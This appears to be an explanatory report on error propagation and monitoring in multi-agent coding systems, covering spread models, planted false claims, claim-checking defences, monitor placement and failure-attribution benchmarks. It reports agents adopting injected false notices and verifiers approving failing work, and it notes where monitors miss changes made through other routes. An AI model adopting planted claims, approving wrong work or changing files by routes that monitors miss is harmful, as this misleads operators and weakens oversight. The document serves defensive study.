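An exact comparison also fails if the subagents use different names for the same field. A model could match the names, but models are unreliable checkers. When the verifiers in *TeamBench* gave a verdict on work that failed the tests, they approved it 49.4% of the time. Comparing two short lists is easier than judging a whole solution, so the error rate should be lower, but not zero.

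### Testing the interface before work splits

Agents can also agree on a test instead of a description. For the login feature, this would work as follows:

1. The orchestrator writes a sample of what the server will send for a 30-minute session: `{"session_lifetime": 1800}`.
2. It writes two tests from that sample. The server code has to produce the sample. The browser code, given the sample, has to keep the user logged in after two seconds and log the user out after 30 minutes.
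3. The harness runs both tests against simple stand-in code to confirm that they work, then stores them where the subagents can't edit them.
4. Both subagents receive both tests and start work. The harness runs the tests on each half, and again after the merge.

If a client subagent read 1800 as milliseconds, its test would fail while it was still working on its half. The auditor would also have a record of the agreed unit, even if no message mentioned the unit.

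*CooperAgents* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from experiments on CooperBench tasks with GPT-5.5. Two agents worked one after the other, and the second had to keep passing a runnable check that the first had written for its own feature. On 14 tasks with closely connected features, this raised the number of successes from 5 to 8. All three gains came from tasks in which the second agent had previously broken the first agent's feature. On each of two other sets of tasks, one fewer task succeeded with the checks. When the agents worked in parallel on the 14 tasks, similar checks raised the number of successes only from 2 to 3. The numbers are tiny, and the agents wrote their checks after coding a feature, not before splitting the work. Still, the results suggest that a check helps only if it targets a fault that occurs in practice.

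The harness should run the tests itself instead of telling the subagents to run them. Du and colleagues gave new agents working rules that earlier agents had developed, such as a requirement to check interface changes against a written specification and current test results. The new agents' code passed 25.4% of test cases without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 points.

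Interface tests have three main limits. The first is that the orchestrator has to know the interface before anyone writes the code. That's easy for one field, but harder when two features change the same functions. In one *CooperAgents* experiment, a planner tried to divide such tasks into separate regions of code, but 12 of 14 merges still conflicted. Nobody could tell exactly which lines a feature would change until an agent had written it.

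The test can also contain an unstated assumption. Du and colleagues audited CooperBench and found that in 183 of its 652 tasks, the hidden tests contradicted the written specification or required something it left open. For example, one setting is named `compress` in the specification but `compression` in the test. Some failures in the original study may therefore have come from the tasks themselves. But the coordination gap remained on the other 469 tasks, where GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66.3% alone and 59.1% with two equal partners. It therefore helps to show the subagents the interface tests, so that they can see any choice the orchestrator made without mentioning it.

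An interface can also change after work starts. In another CooperBench task, one agent replaced `edit_file`, which edited a single file, with `edit_files`, which accepted several. Its partner kept working from the old version, and the merged code passed a list of files to a command that took a single file name. After such a change, the harness would need to rerun the interface tests and tell every subagent that depends on the interface.

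If the orchestrator can't settle the interface in advance, it can have the subagents work in sequence, as Cognition's Yan originally advised. *CooperAgents* looked for cases where a single agent got a feature right but a team broke it. This happened in 7 of 28 tasks when the agents worked in parallel and in none when each started from the previous agent's finished code.

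## Whether errors grow as they spread between subagents

The client and server subagents went wrong separately because neither mentioned its time unit. When an agent does put a mistake in a message, other agents may repeat and build on it, but each new reader may also notice and correct it. Studies have found both outcomes. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the readers can check the claim against anything besides the message.

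### How one false claim comes to look like agreement

Suppose a testing subagent runs the session tests, mistakes them for the migration test, and reports that the migration test has passed. These messages follow:

| From and to | Text | What the sender relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing to orchestrator | "The migration test has passed." | The output of the wrong test |
| Orchestrator to server | "The migration test has passed, so you can add the column." | The testing subagent's report |
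| Server to orchestrator | "Added the expiry column now that the migration test passes." | The orchestrator's message |
| Documentation to orchestrator | "The changelog now notes that the migration test passed before the schema change." | The server subagent's commit message |

Three subagents have told the orchestrator that the test passed, but only one of them ran it. If that subagent had a 10% chance of misreading the result, the chance that all three reports are wrong is also 10%. It would be 0.1% if each had run the test and had an independent 10% chance of misreading it. The orchestrator had passed the claim to the server subagent, then took that subagent's repetition of it as confirmation.

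An auditor should therefore count a claim's sources rather than the number of times it is mentioned. The auditor can follow the parent IDs from the server subagent's report back to the testing subagent and its command record, which lists the session tests. The documentation subagent got the claim from a commit message, so tracing its report also requires a record of what it read.

### A model of how a claim spreads

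Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model this process in *From Spark to Fire* much as epidemiologists model an infection. They follow one false claim through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it, but not if the output mentions the claim only to reject it. For example, the server subagent adopts the claim about the migration test by adding the column, even if it never mentions the test.

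The model uses these symbols:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, where a round gives each agent one chance to influence its readers.
- *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 if it doesn't. The matrix *A* holds all these values.
- β is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in one round, whether through correction, outside checks or forgetting.
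- *S*(*t*) is the average of all the *s*ᵢ(*t*), which is the share of agents expected to hold the claim.

The probability for each agent changes as follows:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The term before the plus sign covers an agent that already held the claim and didn't drop it. The rest covers an agent that didn't hold the claim and picked it up from at least one other agent. The product ∏ⱼ is the chance that it didn't pick up the claim from any of them.

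While few agents hold the claim, their attempts to pass it on rarely overlap, so the model can simply add them up. If **s**(*t*) is the list of all the agents' probabilities and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, then:

**s**(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*)

The growth rate depends on the spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*). This is the size of the largest eigenvalue, a number by which *A* scales some list of values without changing their proportions. Early spread is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) each round, so the claim grows if

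βρ(*A*) > δ

Xie and colleagues define *A* by who reads whom. Defining it by who writes to whom would give the same ρ(*A*), because transposing a matrix doesn't change its eigenvalues.

With five agents, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the claim dies out in a two-way star but grows in a full mesh. In the star, an orchestrator exchanges messages with four subagents that don't message each other. If the orchestrator starts with the value 2 and each subagent with 1, adding up what each agent reads gives 4 for the orchestrator and 2 for each subagent. Every value has doubled, so ρ(*A*) = 2 and βρ(*A*) = 0.4, which is less than δ. In the mesh, every agent reads the other four. If all start with 1, all end with 4, so ρ(*A*) = 4 and βρ(*A*) = 0.8, which is greater than δ.

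The table below uses the full equation to calculate the share of agents expected to hold the claim when one agent starts with it.

| Round | Star, starting with a subagent | Star, starting with the orchestrator | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 11% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% | 28% |
| 5 | 7% | 11% | 30% |

In the mesh, the share levels off at about 31%, so growth doesn't mean every agent ends up believing the claim. In the star, a claim that starts with the orchestrator spreads before it fades, because four subagents read it at once. That could do damage if the server subagent changes the schema during the first round.

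In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(*A*) = 0 and the growth condition fails however large β is. An error can still pass down the chain once. If each agent writes only to the next and has one chance to pass on the error, an error from the first agent reaches the fifth with probability β⁴, which is 0.16% when β = 0.2 and 66% when β = 0.9. Even when the growth condition shows that an error can't keep circulating, the error may still reach the agent that writes the final code.

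### What happened in six agent frameworks

To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and let the group exchange messages for five rounds. They counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement, then chose the values of β and δ that best matched the results.

| Arrangement | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(*A*) | Infected at the end |
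|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The chain reached 92% even though it failed the growth condition. The low values of δ are also weak evidence about real mistakes, because the codeword had no meaning and no agent had a reason to correct it. The experiment shows how agents copy text, but they may treat a factual claim differently.

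The researchers next used a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in six agent frameworks with three or four agents each. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the notice. In the other, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Some teams included reviewers or quality testers, but these didn't reliably stop the spread. However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models normally treat as authoritative.

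When the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages, the claims corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs for nearly every combination of framework and task, though the rate reached 46.7% in one. Messages that the researchers made to look like a legitimate part of the work corrupted the result far more often. The rate was at least 76.7% for each type of task in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 32% to 52%.

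The agents seem to have judged a claim partly by how it was presented. This is a problem for honest mistakes too, because a subagent's false report normally looks just like a true one. For example, a mistaken report that "the migration test has passed" still comes from the right sender, in the right form, at the expected time.

How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, an error that started with the orchestrator infected the whole system, while one that started with a worker reached an average infection rate of 9.7%. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. Operators can use this difference to decide where to place a monitor, and it gives auditors a reason to read the orchestrator's messages first.

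Late corrections also have more to undo. When the researchers intervened at the second step, an average of 1.0 rounds already contained the error, compared with 3.9 at the sixth. This measures how much wrong material had accumulated, not whether the agents resisted correction. If someone finds the mistake about the migration test an hour later, sending the orchestrator a corrected message won't remove the new database column, change any code that uses it, or fix the changelog.

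### Tracing claims and blocking false ones

Xie and colleagues' defence puts software between the agents, so the agents can keep their existing roles and connections. It handles each message as follows:

1. It splits the message into individual claims.
2. It compares each claim with a graph of earlier ones, which records their sources, what supports or contradicts them, and whether anything has confirmed them. A claim that follows from confirmed claims is green, one that contradicts them is red, and any other is yellow.
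3. It handles yellow claims according to a setting chosen by the operator. The fast setting forwards them with a warning label. The balanced setting checks those from agents that combine or summarise other agents' work. The strict setting checks them all, by looking for outside evidence and having a model judge it.
4. If any claim is red, it returns the message to the sender with the evidence against that claim. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes whatever is still red and delivers the rest.

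If the software can't settle a yellow claim, it forwards the claim with a label but never marks it as confirmed, so repetition can't turn the claim into an accepted fact. The three reports about the migration test would all stay yellow until the software found evidence that the right test had run.

The table below averages the results over three frameworks and three ways of presenting a false claim.

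| Defence | No false claim in the result | Result also usable | Tokens per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, the fast setting kept out one type of false claim in only 58.3% of runs. The researchers also tested two existing defences, one that blocked whole messages and one that restricted which agent could act next. These defences kept the false claim out of 79% and 76% of results respectively, but they often stopped the work altogether, so only 11% and 16% of runs gave a usable result.

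Xie and colleagues then removed parts of their defence. With no defence, 2.2% of runs stayed clean. When the software could screen and check claims but couldn't quarantine them or send messages back, 3.1% stayed clean, and a run used 34,991 tokens, compared with 7,365 with no defence. Without screening and checking, 14.4% stayed clean. Without splitting messages into claims, 40.0% did, though results varied greatly between runs. Detecting an error therefore did little to contain it unless the software could also isolate the claim or make the sender withdraw it. A monitor that only logs warnings can help an auditor afterwards, but it doesn't protect the agents that read the message.

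The defence checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers built for tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. A new software project has no such knowledge base, but a coding system can often get better evidence by running commands. The command record shows whether the migration test passed, and the server code shows which unit it sends. The defence software can also replay old logs to find where a claim entered a run and which agents adopted it.

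### How much the arrangement of agents amplifies errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Who checks the agents' work | Error amplification | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
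|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Only the agent itself | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | Nobody; software joins their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | The other agents | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | The orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator, with subagents that also talk | Both | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The researchers define the figure of 17.2 as the extra computation that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from tokens in the traces. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often; the researchers put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model of performance, error amplification had no significant effect of its own once they accounted for the other measures (*p* = 0.658).

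The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates for a team of four. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers *n* workers that each make an error with probability *p*, in a system that fails if any error reaches the final result. The system's failure probability can't exceed *np*, so four workers can fail at most four times as often as one. If *p* is 10% and errors are independent, the system's failure probability is at most 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

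An orchestrator that corrects a share *d* of the errors lowers the maximum ratio to *n*(1 − *d*). With four workers, correcting 75% of errors guarantees that the team fails no more often than one worker. However, this comparison is unfair to teams, because a single agent doing the whole job would also have to get all four parts right.

How the agents were arranged made less difference in software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, a single agent solved an average of 52.2% of tasks, an orchestrator with subagents 50.6%, and independent agents 44.4%. Each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 tasks, so small differences are weak evidence. The models were from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest.

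Kim and colleagues also found that agents can remove errors. When agents checked each other's work, factual errors were 22.7% lower on average than with a single agent, and 31.4% lower in financial analysis, where agents can easily compare numbers. The rate of rounding and unit conversion errors was 18.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 20.9–24.1% with one agent. It rose to 26.4% when the subagents also talked to each other, as rounding errors spread among them. An orchestrator that compares the login subagents' numbers can therefore catch a mistake it would miss if it only joined their code.

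### When later agents correct earlier ones

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors usually shrank along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false content (lower is better).

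In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The table below shows what happened to claims between one agent and the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| An error became milder | 19.4% |
| An error stayed the same | 21.3% |
| An error became worse | 7.3% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
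| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Seeing earlier answers seems to have helped the later agents, but by less than the main result suggests. In the main experiment, the averages for each model match the averages for each position, which indicates that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The score could therefore have fallen because the later models made fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test that changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it wrote last, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first.

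An agent that looked up outside documents was more accurate, at 0.815, than the three-agent chain. Rewriting an answer can remove doubtful claims without anyone checking whether they are true. In a coding system, a later agent might delete "the migration test has passed" from a report because nothing supports it, even if the test did pass. The orchestrator would then keep the schema ban in place for no reason.

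### Errors that spread through the code

Agents can also inherit errors without reading a false message. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build in stages. Each agent kept the same session and its own code from stage to stage, and nobody told it whether its code had passed the hidden tests for each stage. Overall, the agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features passed the final tests. The strongest agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features.

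Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing it. Some of this gap must come from difficult features and weaker agents, which would cause more failures at every stage. But 72.9% of the later stages that failed had an inherited defect.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The tests agents ran on their own work rarely covered earlier stages. Each agent worked alone and had access to its own history. A subagent that takes over unfamiliar code has less information about what the code should do, but Cognition found that a fresh reviewer may question choices the author took for granted.

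Bugs can also disable the checks that should catch them. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) traces errors made by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 as it extended software through a series of milestones. In about 57% of the error chains, the agent had changed the right part of the code but introduced a bug. Such bugs frequently prevented later tests from running, so a missing test result should never count as a pass.

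### When a review removes more errors than it adds

Researchers identified weak checking as a major problem before most of these experiments. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 150 traces closely to develop a list of 14 types of failure, then built a collection of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. The list has three groups:

- **System design.** For example, the orchestrator's instructions leave out something a subagent needs.
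- **Misalignment between agents.** For example, one agent ignores another's message or fails to ask a necessary question.
- **Verification.** For example, an agent approves work that is wrong or stops before checking it.

The systems in that collection are now old, but researchers still use the list. *ToMAS* (2026) turns some of the failures between agents into a benchmark. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts the list to agents with private information. It leaves out three of the original failures, including lost conversation history, because they don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

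*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the 2025 list to newer models that investigate faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. Two other models had similar gaps. These results show that agents often looked at a wrong result and accepted it. They don't prove that weak checks caused the failures, because a result must already be wrong before an agent can wrongly approve it.

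A review can also introduce errors. Suppose a share *e* of claims is wrong beforehand, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong claims but spoils a share *b* of the correct ones. The share that is wrong afterwards is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

The review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*, where *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong claims the reviewer corrects, and *b* is the share of correct claims it spoils. Suppose a reviewer corrects half the wrong claims and spoils 3% of the correct ones. If 20% of claims are wrong, the review lowers this to 12.4%. If only 2% are wrong, it raises the share to 3.9%. This may help explain why adding agents tends to help most where a single agent does badly. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks, and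 *TeamBench* reports a similar pattern.

Reviewers do better when they can see the results of running the code. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a coding agent called a function that didn't exist in an engineering library. The program failed, and a reviewing agent identified the problem from the error message. In another case, the reviewer's suggested fix caused a new error, but the agents recovered in a later attempt. These are only two examples, but they show that running the code can expose a reviewer's mistakes as well as a coding agent's.

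A reviewer that relies on another agent's account can inherit its errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Asadi et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one agent describes a change to access rules as routine, so the next agent assigns it to a general programmer instead of a security expert, who might have seen the danger. Discussion can also eliminate correct opinions, as in one case described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where criticism from other agents made a correct minority opinion disappear.

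An operator also needs proof that a review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) requires evidence that the reviewer received all the material, returned a usable answer and was independent of the agent that did the work. The study found three ways its own software could count a failed review as successful. Its results cover only what reviewers reported, so they don't show whether the software improved.

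In the spread model, effective checks raise δ, the chance that an agent drops a false claim. In the five-agent mesh with β = 0.2, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 would make the claim die out. Lowering β below 0.125 with δ still at 0.5 would also stop it, for example by making agents less willing to accept claims without evidence. Xie and colleagues fitted these values to codewords and planted claims, so they may not apply to ordinary coding mistakes.

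For the migration test, the harness could do both by attaching the command record to every message that mentions the result. The server subagent could then see that the testing subagent had run the session tests, and the orchestrator could see that its three reports came from one command. The harness should also block the schema change until the right test passes, in case neither the server subagent nor the orchestrator checks the record.

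## Finding the faulty message during a run and after it

If the testing subagent mistakes the session tests for the migration test, the harness can still use a monitor to stop its false report before the orchestrator reads it. A monitor is a program or model that reads messages or actions during a run and can raise an alarm or stop them. If nothing stops the report and the user later complains, someone has to find it in the log. Researchers call identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure "failure attribution". By then the column is already in the database, but the auditor has the whole log and knows that something failed, while a monitor has only seconds to decide and doesn't know how the run will end.

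### Where a monitor can sit

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026), a study of a production system that writes, tests and repairs software, describes three points where a monitor can intervene: when the harness calls a model, when an agent calls a tool, and when an agent commits its changes. A message reaches its recipient as part of a model call, so a monitor on model calls can read it before delivery. The table below applies these three points to the run in which m2, the orchestrator's message to the server subagent, left out the schema ban.

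| Position | What the monitor sees | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The text of m2, without the ban | The server subagent starting work from incomplete instructions | A subagent that gets the ban and ignores it |
| Before a tool call | A request to edit a file under `db/` | The edit | A harmful change that breaks no rule, such as a timer in the wrong unit |
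| Before a commit | All the subagent's changes together | Faulty code reaching the other agents | Damage outside the repository, such as a change to a live database |

A monitor that acts early has less to undo but less evidence. Before delivery, it has to predict from m2 what the server subagent will do. Before the tool call, it can see which file the subagent wants to change. Before a commit that combines both halves of the login feature, it can run the end-to-end test and find the conflict over the time unit.

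Tool calls were unusually easy to monitor in the system that Shaikh and colleagues studied. Its agents had seven tools and no general command line, so the software could monitor every route to a file. A coding agent that can run any command could change the schema through a script. A rule that checks only the editing tool would miss that change, so the monitor has to watch the files too.

### What rules, statistics and model judges detect

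A rule checks for something its author thought of in advance. For example, a rule could require every claim about a test to link to a command record showing that the test finished with a passing exit code. The testing subagent's report, "The migration test has passed", links to a record for the session tests, so the harness would hold it. The rule takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it would miss "the migration looks good" unless the subagent had to put test results in a separate field.

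A statistical check looks for messages or runs that differ from the usual pattern, for example in length, timing, repetition or similarity to other texts. It might flag a four-word delegation from an orchestrator that normally writes eighty words, or a subagent that asks the same question six times. It would probably pass m3, the orchestrator's message to the client subagent, because m3 has an ordinary length, recipient and wording and lacks only the time unit.

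A model judge can check a message's meaning. If the harness gives it m2 and the user's request and asks whether m2 keeps every restriction, it can detect that the schema ban is missing. It needs the request because m2 seems sensible on its own. It could also find the missing unit in m3, especially if it is instructed to check units. However, a judge adds a model call for every message it checks, and it can accept a false claim that looks like a normal part of the work.

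The evidence on statistical checks is mixed. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how early methods could predict that a run would fail, using 376 coding runs and 660 runs in which an agent used tools to help a simulated user. Each method's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. After the first quarter of a coding run, a method that used only the run's size scored 0.79. Adding information about which steps depended on which earlier ones barely improved the score. On the simulated-user runs, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete record.

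The coding result probably overstates what a live monitor could do. Failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter than successful ones, and the researchers defined the first quarter by the run's eventual length. The length of the first quarter therefore gave the method indirect information about when the run would end, which a live monitor wouldn't have. Even an accurate warning of this kind would apply to the whole run and wouldn't identify a faulty message.

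### Loops of successful calls

Web services commonly count errors and cut off a component that produces too many. Shaikh and colleagues found that this works badly for agents. They examined 147 incidents from 81 runs of their system and concluded that delegations mostly fail through a series of actions that succeed but no longer change the outcome. In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify the work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so counting errors could not have detected the loop, which ended only when a person killed the run.

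They didn't sort the incidents into categories and count them, so the claim that loops dominate is their judgement about one system they built. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 120 single-agent runs in which loops of repeated actions were also among the recurring problems.

The client subagent could get into such a loop after the user's complaint. It might keep running its own session test, which would pass each time because it contains the same mistake about the unit as the code.

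The system now measures progress to catch loops. It stops an agent after four identical tool calls, or after four turns in which the agent neither gets new information nor changes anything. Rereading a file counts as getting new information only if the file's contents have changed. The monitor needs each call's name and arguments and a hash of the result, but not the message text.

A poor measure of progress can do as much harm as a loop. One version of the monitor judged progress by comparing the name of the failing check between repair attempts. That name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the monitor stopped every model-driven repair on the third round. In one run, all six components had been working, but only three were working at the end. The agent repairing one of the lost components had gone from a crash to five failing tests, then to two, when the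 monitor stopped it for lack of progress.

### Agents that revise each other's answers

A system can have a second agent read the first one's reasoning and reconsider the answer before anyone uses it, instead of raising an alarm. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, tested this on four-option multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered independently, then read each other's reasoning and answered again. A third model, Llama 3.2, read both sets of reasoning and both revised answers and gave a final answer.

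The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. The numbers of questions follow from the reported percentages.

| Subject | Phi-3 alone | Phi-3 revised | Gemma-2 alone | Gemma-2 revised | Llama 3.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58 questions) | 60.3% | 93.1% | 87.9% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Machine learning (110) | 94.5% | 98.2% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Networking (98) | 83.7% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

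Across the three subjects, Phi-3 corrected 37 wrong answers and changed 6 right ones to wrong. Gemma-2, which was initially more accurate, corrected 14 and changed 10 to wrong. On networking, the judge did worse than Gemma-2 alone. Reading another agent's reasoning therefore helped most where the reader was weak and did some harm where it was already strong.

Despite the title, the experiment provides little evidence about monitoring messages. Sakib and Das define a warning signal, the distance between two agents' reasoning, as one minus the similarity of the texts. But they don't report how often a large distance coincided with a wrong answer, or how many false alarms it would have raised. In the login feature, the distance would probably be small, because the two subagents' accounts of how a session expires could be nearly identical and still assume different units. The models were also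 small and old, and they chose from four options, which a coding agent doesn't do.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if faulty messages are rare. Suppose a coding system sends 10,000 messages, of which 50 (0.5%) are faulty. The monitor detects 90% of the faulty messages and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises 45 true alarms and about 498 false ones (5% of 9,950), so about 8% of its alarms are right. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, a person needs about 18 hours to find the 45 faulty messages.

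In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are faulty, *d* is the share of those that the monitor detects, and *f* is the share of sound messages that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more of the faulty messages hardly helps here. Even if the monitor caught all 50, only 9% of its alarms would be right. To make half the alarms right, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

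A second check can do this, depending on how the operator combines it with the first. In the table below, the second check also detects 90% of faulty messages.

| Arrangement | Faulty messages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Alarm only if both checks flag the message, and their errors are independent | 41 | 25 | 62% |
| Alarm only if both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 41 | 249 | 14% |
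| Alarm if either check flags it, and their errors are independent | 50 | 970 | 5% |

If the two checks make different mistakes, requiring both to agree removes most false alarms but misses about four more faults. Two model judges that read the same text may well make the same mistakes, so a better second check uses other evidence. If a judge flags the report about the migration test, the harness can look up the command record or run the test again. Only the 543 flagged messages need this second check, so it can take much more time and compute per message than the first.

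False alarms matter more if each one stops the run. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, a run with seven sound messages has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run with 40 has an 87% chance. An operator could have the monitor block a message only when the next action is hard to undo, such as changing the schema, and otherwise add a note to the log.

Shaikh and colleagues describe twelve incidents in which their own checks blocked correct work. An agent that obeys a mistaken rejection usually gets rejected again and continues until its budget runs out. In the most expensive case, a wrong diagnosis led the system to restrict which files an agent could read and change, excluding the one with the defect. The agent took 107 turns without making an accepted change. Readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from the incident log because nobody recorded all the times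 the checks worked correctly.

Each time their system starts, it now tests 13 of its checks on work known to be correct, and it won't run if any check rejects that work. An operator could test a message monitor the same way. If the monitor raises no false alarms on about 670 sound messages, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.45%, as long as those messages are typical of the ones it will check.

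### How often models name the right agent and step

Researchers began measuring failure attribution systematically in 2025. The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. In 126 of them, which average about 9 steps, software assembled the team of agents automatically. The other 58 average about 29 steps and come from systems that people designed. The original study gave a model the whole record of each run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method was 51% to 54% accurate in identifying the agent and 12.5% to 13.5% accurate in identifying the step.

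*TRAIL* (2025) tested whether models could identify the place and type of every error, rather than the responsible agent. Its annotators found 841 errors in runs on general research questions and on software problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models then available, located 54.6% of the errors in the research runs but only 23.8% in the software runs. It identified both the place and the type correctly for 18.3% of the errors in the research runs and 5.0% in the software runs.

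*AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model for the task. Its training data included 2,476 failed runs with a labelled step, more than half of them on coding problems. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

General models have since improved a great deal. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on part of Who&When. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs by three systems, including 44 by the coding system SWE-Agent. The table below shows some of the best results from 2026.

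| Auditor | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Who&When, shorter | 65.1% | 52.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, shorter | 66.7% | 50.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in repeated tests | Who&When, shorter | not reported | 45.2–50.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Who&When, longer | 78.6% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
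| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, longer | 82.1% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Agent that searches the full log | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| The same agent, with replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Judging by the percentages they report, Zheng and colleagues tested 63 shorter runs and 28 longer ones, so one more correct answer on a longer run adds 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues tested older models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the best models now find the exact step in about half of the shorter runs, roughly four times the original method's accuracy on the whole dataset.

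A near miss is more common than an exact answer. In *DeFA* (2026), a method that judged Who&When runs one step at a time named the exact faulty step in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is less useful in short runs, because a margin of three steps either side of the middle covers seven steps of a nine-step run.

The internal activations of some models appear to contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models as they read a failed run. When asked directly, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the shorter runs with any of three prompts. A classifier trained on its activations found the step in 47.6%. This method requires an auditing model whose internals are accessible and a set of labelled failures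 for training.

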